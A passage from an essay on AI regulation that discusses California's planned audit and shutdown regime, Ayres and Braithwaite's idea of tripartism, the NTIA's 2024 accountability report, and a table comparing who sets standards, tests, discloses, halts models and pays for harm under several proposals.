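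Speed is a problem because a law that California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it an urgency measure, effective on signature, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both, but a few defections could block it. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

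Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research. The omission may be an oversight in a short statement, but the cap is also the recommendation that would restrict developers most directly.

### Giving a public group the regulator's file

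Under California's plan, almost no one except the company, its auditor and officials could read the full findings. If officials ignored a serious one, others might not know. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed this kind of weakness in *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book on how governments should deal with business.

They began from the observation that regulators and companies do better by cooperating than by fighting over every rule. A company that admits its problems can fix them sooner, and an inspector who trusts it can spend time elsewhere. But a friendly relationship between two parties who meet every month also makes capture easier, meaning that the regulator starts to serve the company. Their remedy, which they called "tripartism", brings in a third party, a public-interest group with three rights:

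- It can see all the information the regulator has.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

A company then gains little by capturing the regulator, because it still faces a group that has read the same file and can go to court. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that the group could be captured too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to challenge it and take its place.

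For the nerve-agent chatbot, the third party might be a consumer organisation that employs a chemist. If the auditor reported the misspelling trick and the state accepted a weak fix, the organisation could sue to enforce the standard. Public red-teaming gives its participants no comparable power.

Applying tripartism to AI has drawbacks. Each extra reader of an audit could leak it. A very hostile group could also lead companies to stop volunteering information to the regulator, a danger that Ayres and Braithwaite discussed. Somebody also has to choose the group, and the choice matters because an organisation worried about AI takeover would read the same report very differently from one worried about chatbots and children.

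A narrower version could keep most of the benefit. Cleared staff at two or three accredited groups could read the findings with the exact prompts removed, and the groups could sue officials for failing to apply the standard. California could add this to its plan fairly cheaply. It would involve more parties in oversight, but the groups would have a right to intervene and no duty to test or approve anything. A regulator therefore couldn't excuse its own failure by pointing out that the groups hadn't objected either.

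### An earlier federal attempt

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* after receiving more than 1,400 public comments. The NTIA described accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information, independent evaluators use it to check developers' claims, and regulators, courts and customers impose consequences.

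It made eight recommendations in three groups. Government would offer guidance on audits, disclosure and liability. It would invest in the people, tools and research that evaluation needs. Finally, it would use its regulatory powers, including to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI where necessary, and demand good practice through its purchasing contracts.

The NTIA's report contains most of the parts of later proposals, and the insight that an audit achieves little unless someone acts on it. But it was advice to federal agencies and gave no one the power to halt a model. On liability, it mainly proposed that government and others study how existing rules apply. Ten months later, a new president who favoured self-policing took office. California's plan is more specific about who must do what, and the state's governor-elect has promised legislation, but until a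 bill passes, the plan has the same legal status as the NTIA's report.

### Six tasks and five proposals

The table compares California's plan with the White House Accord and the three federal proposals. "Nobody" means that the main provisions assign the task to no one, so only existing law applies. The federal proposals could still change, and their detailed terms may fill some of the gaps.

Of the proposals, only the SAFE draft assigns responsibility for compensating victims, and only for some of a model's unintended actions. Under the others, victims would rely on general law, which can work against a rich developer but did little for the families suing Character.AI. The SAFE draft also leaves the fewest tasks unassigned, but it does this by giving the federal government control over standards and testing and the power to stop a model. That reduces the problem of many hands but removes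 a check, because there would be no licensed outsider to contradict the officials.

| Task | White House Accord | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | California plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The companies together | Nobody | A new federal regulator | The federal government | The state |
| Testing | Each company and the auditor it hires | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside each company | IVOs licensed by the state |
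| Fixing | The company | The company | The company, if it wants approval | The company, if it wants to release the model | The company, and the state can require it |
| Disclosing | Nobody | The company, through incident reports and other disclosures | To the public: nobody | To the public: nobody | To the state: the company and the IVO. Audit findings to the public: nobody |
| Stopping a model | Nobody | The Commerce Department, by order | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, by refusing release or ordering a halt | The company first, then the state |
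| Paying for harm | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, for some unintended actions | Nobody |
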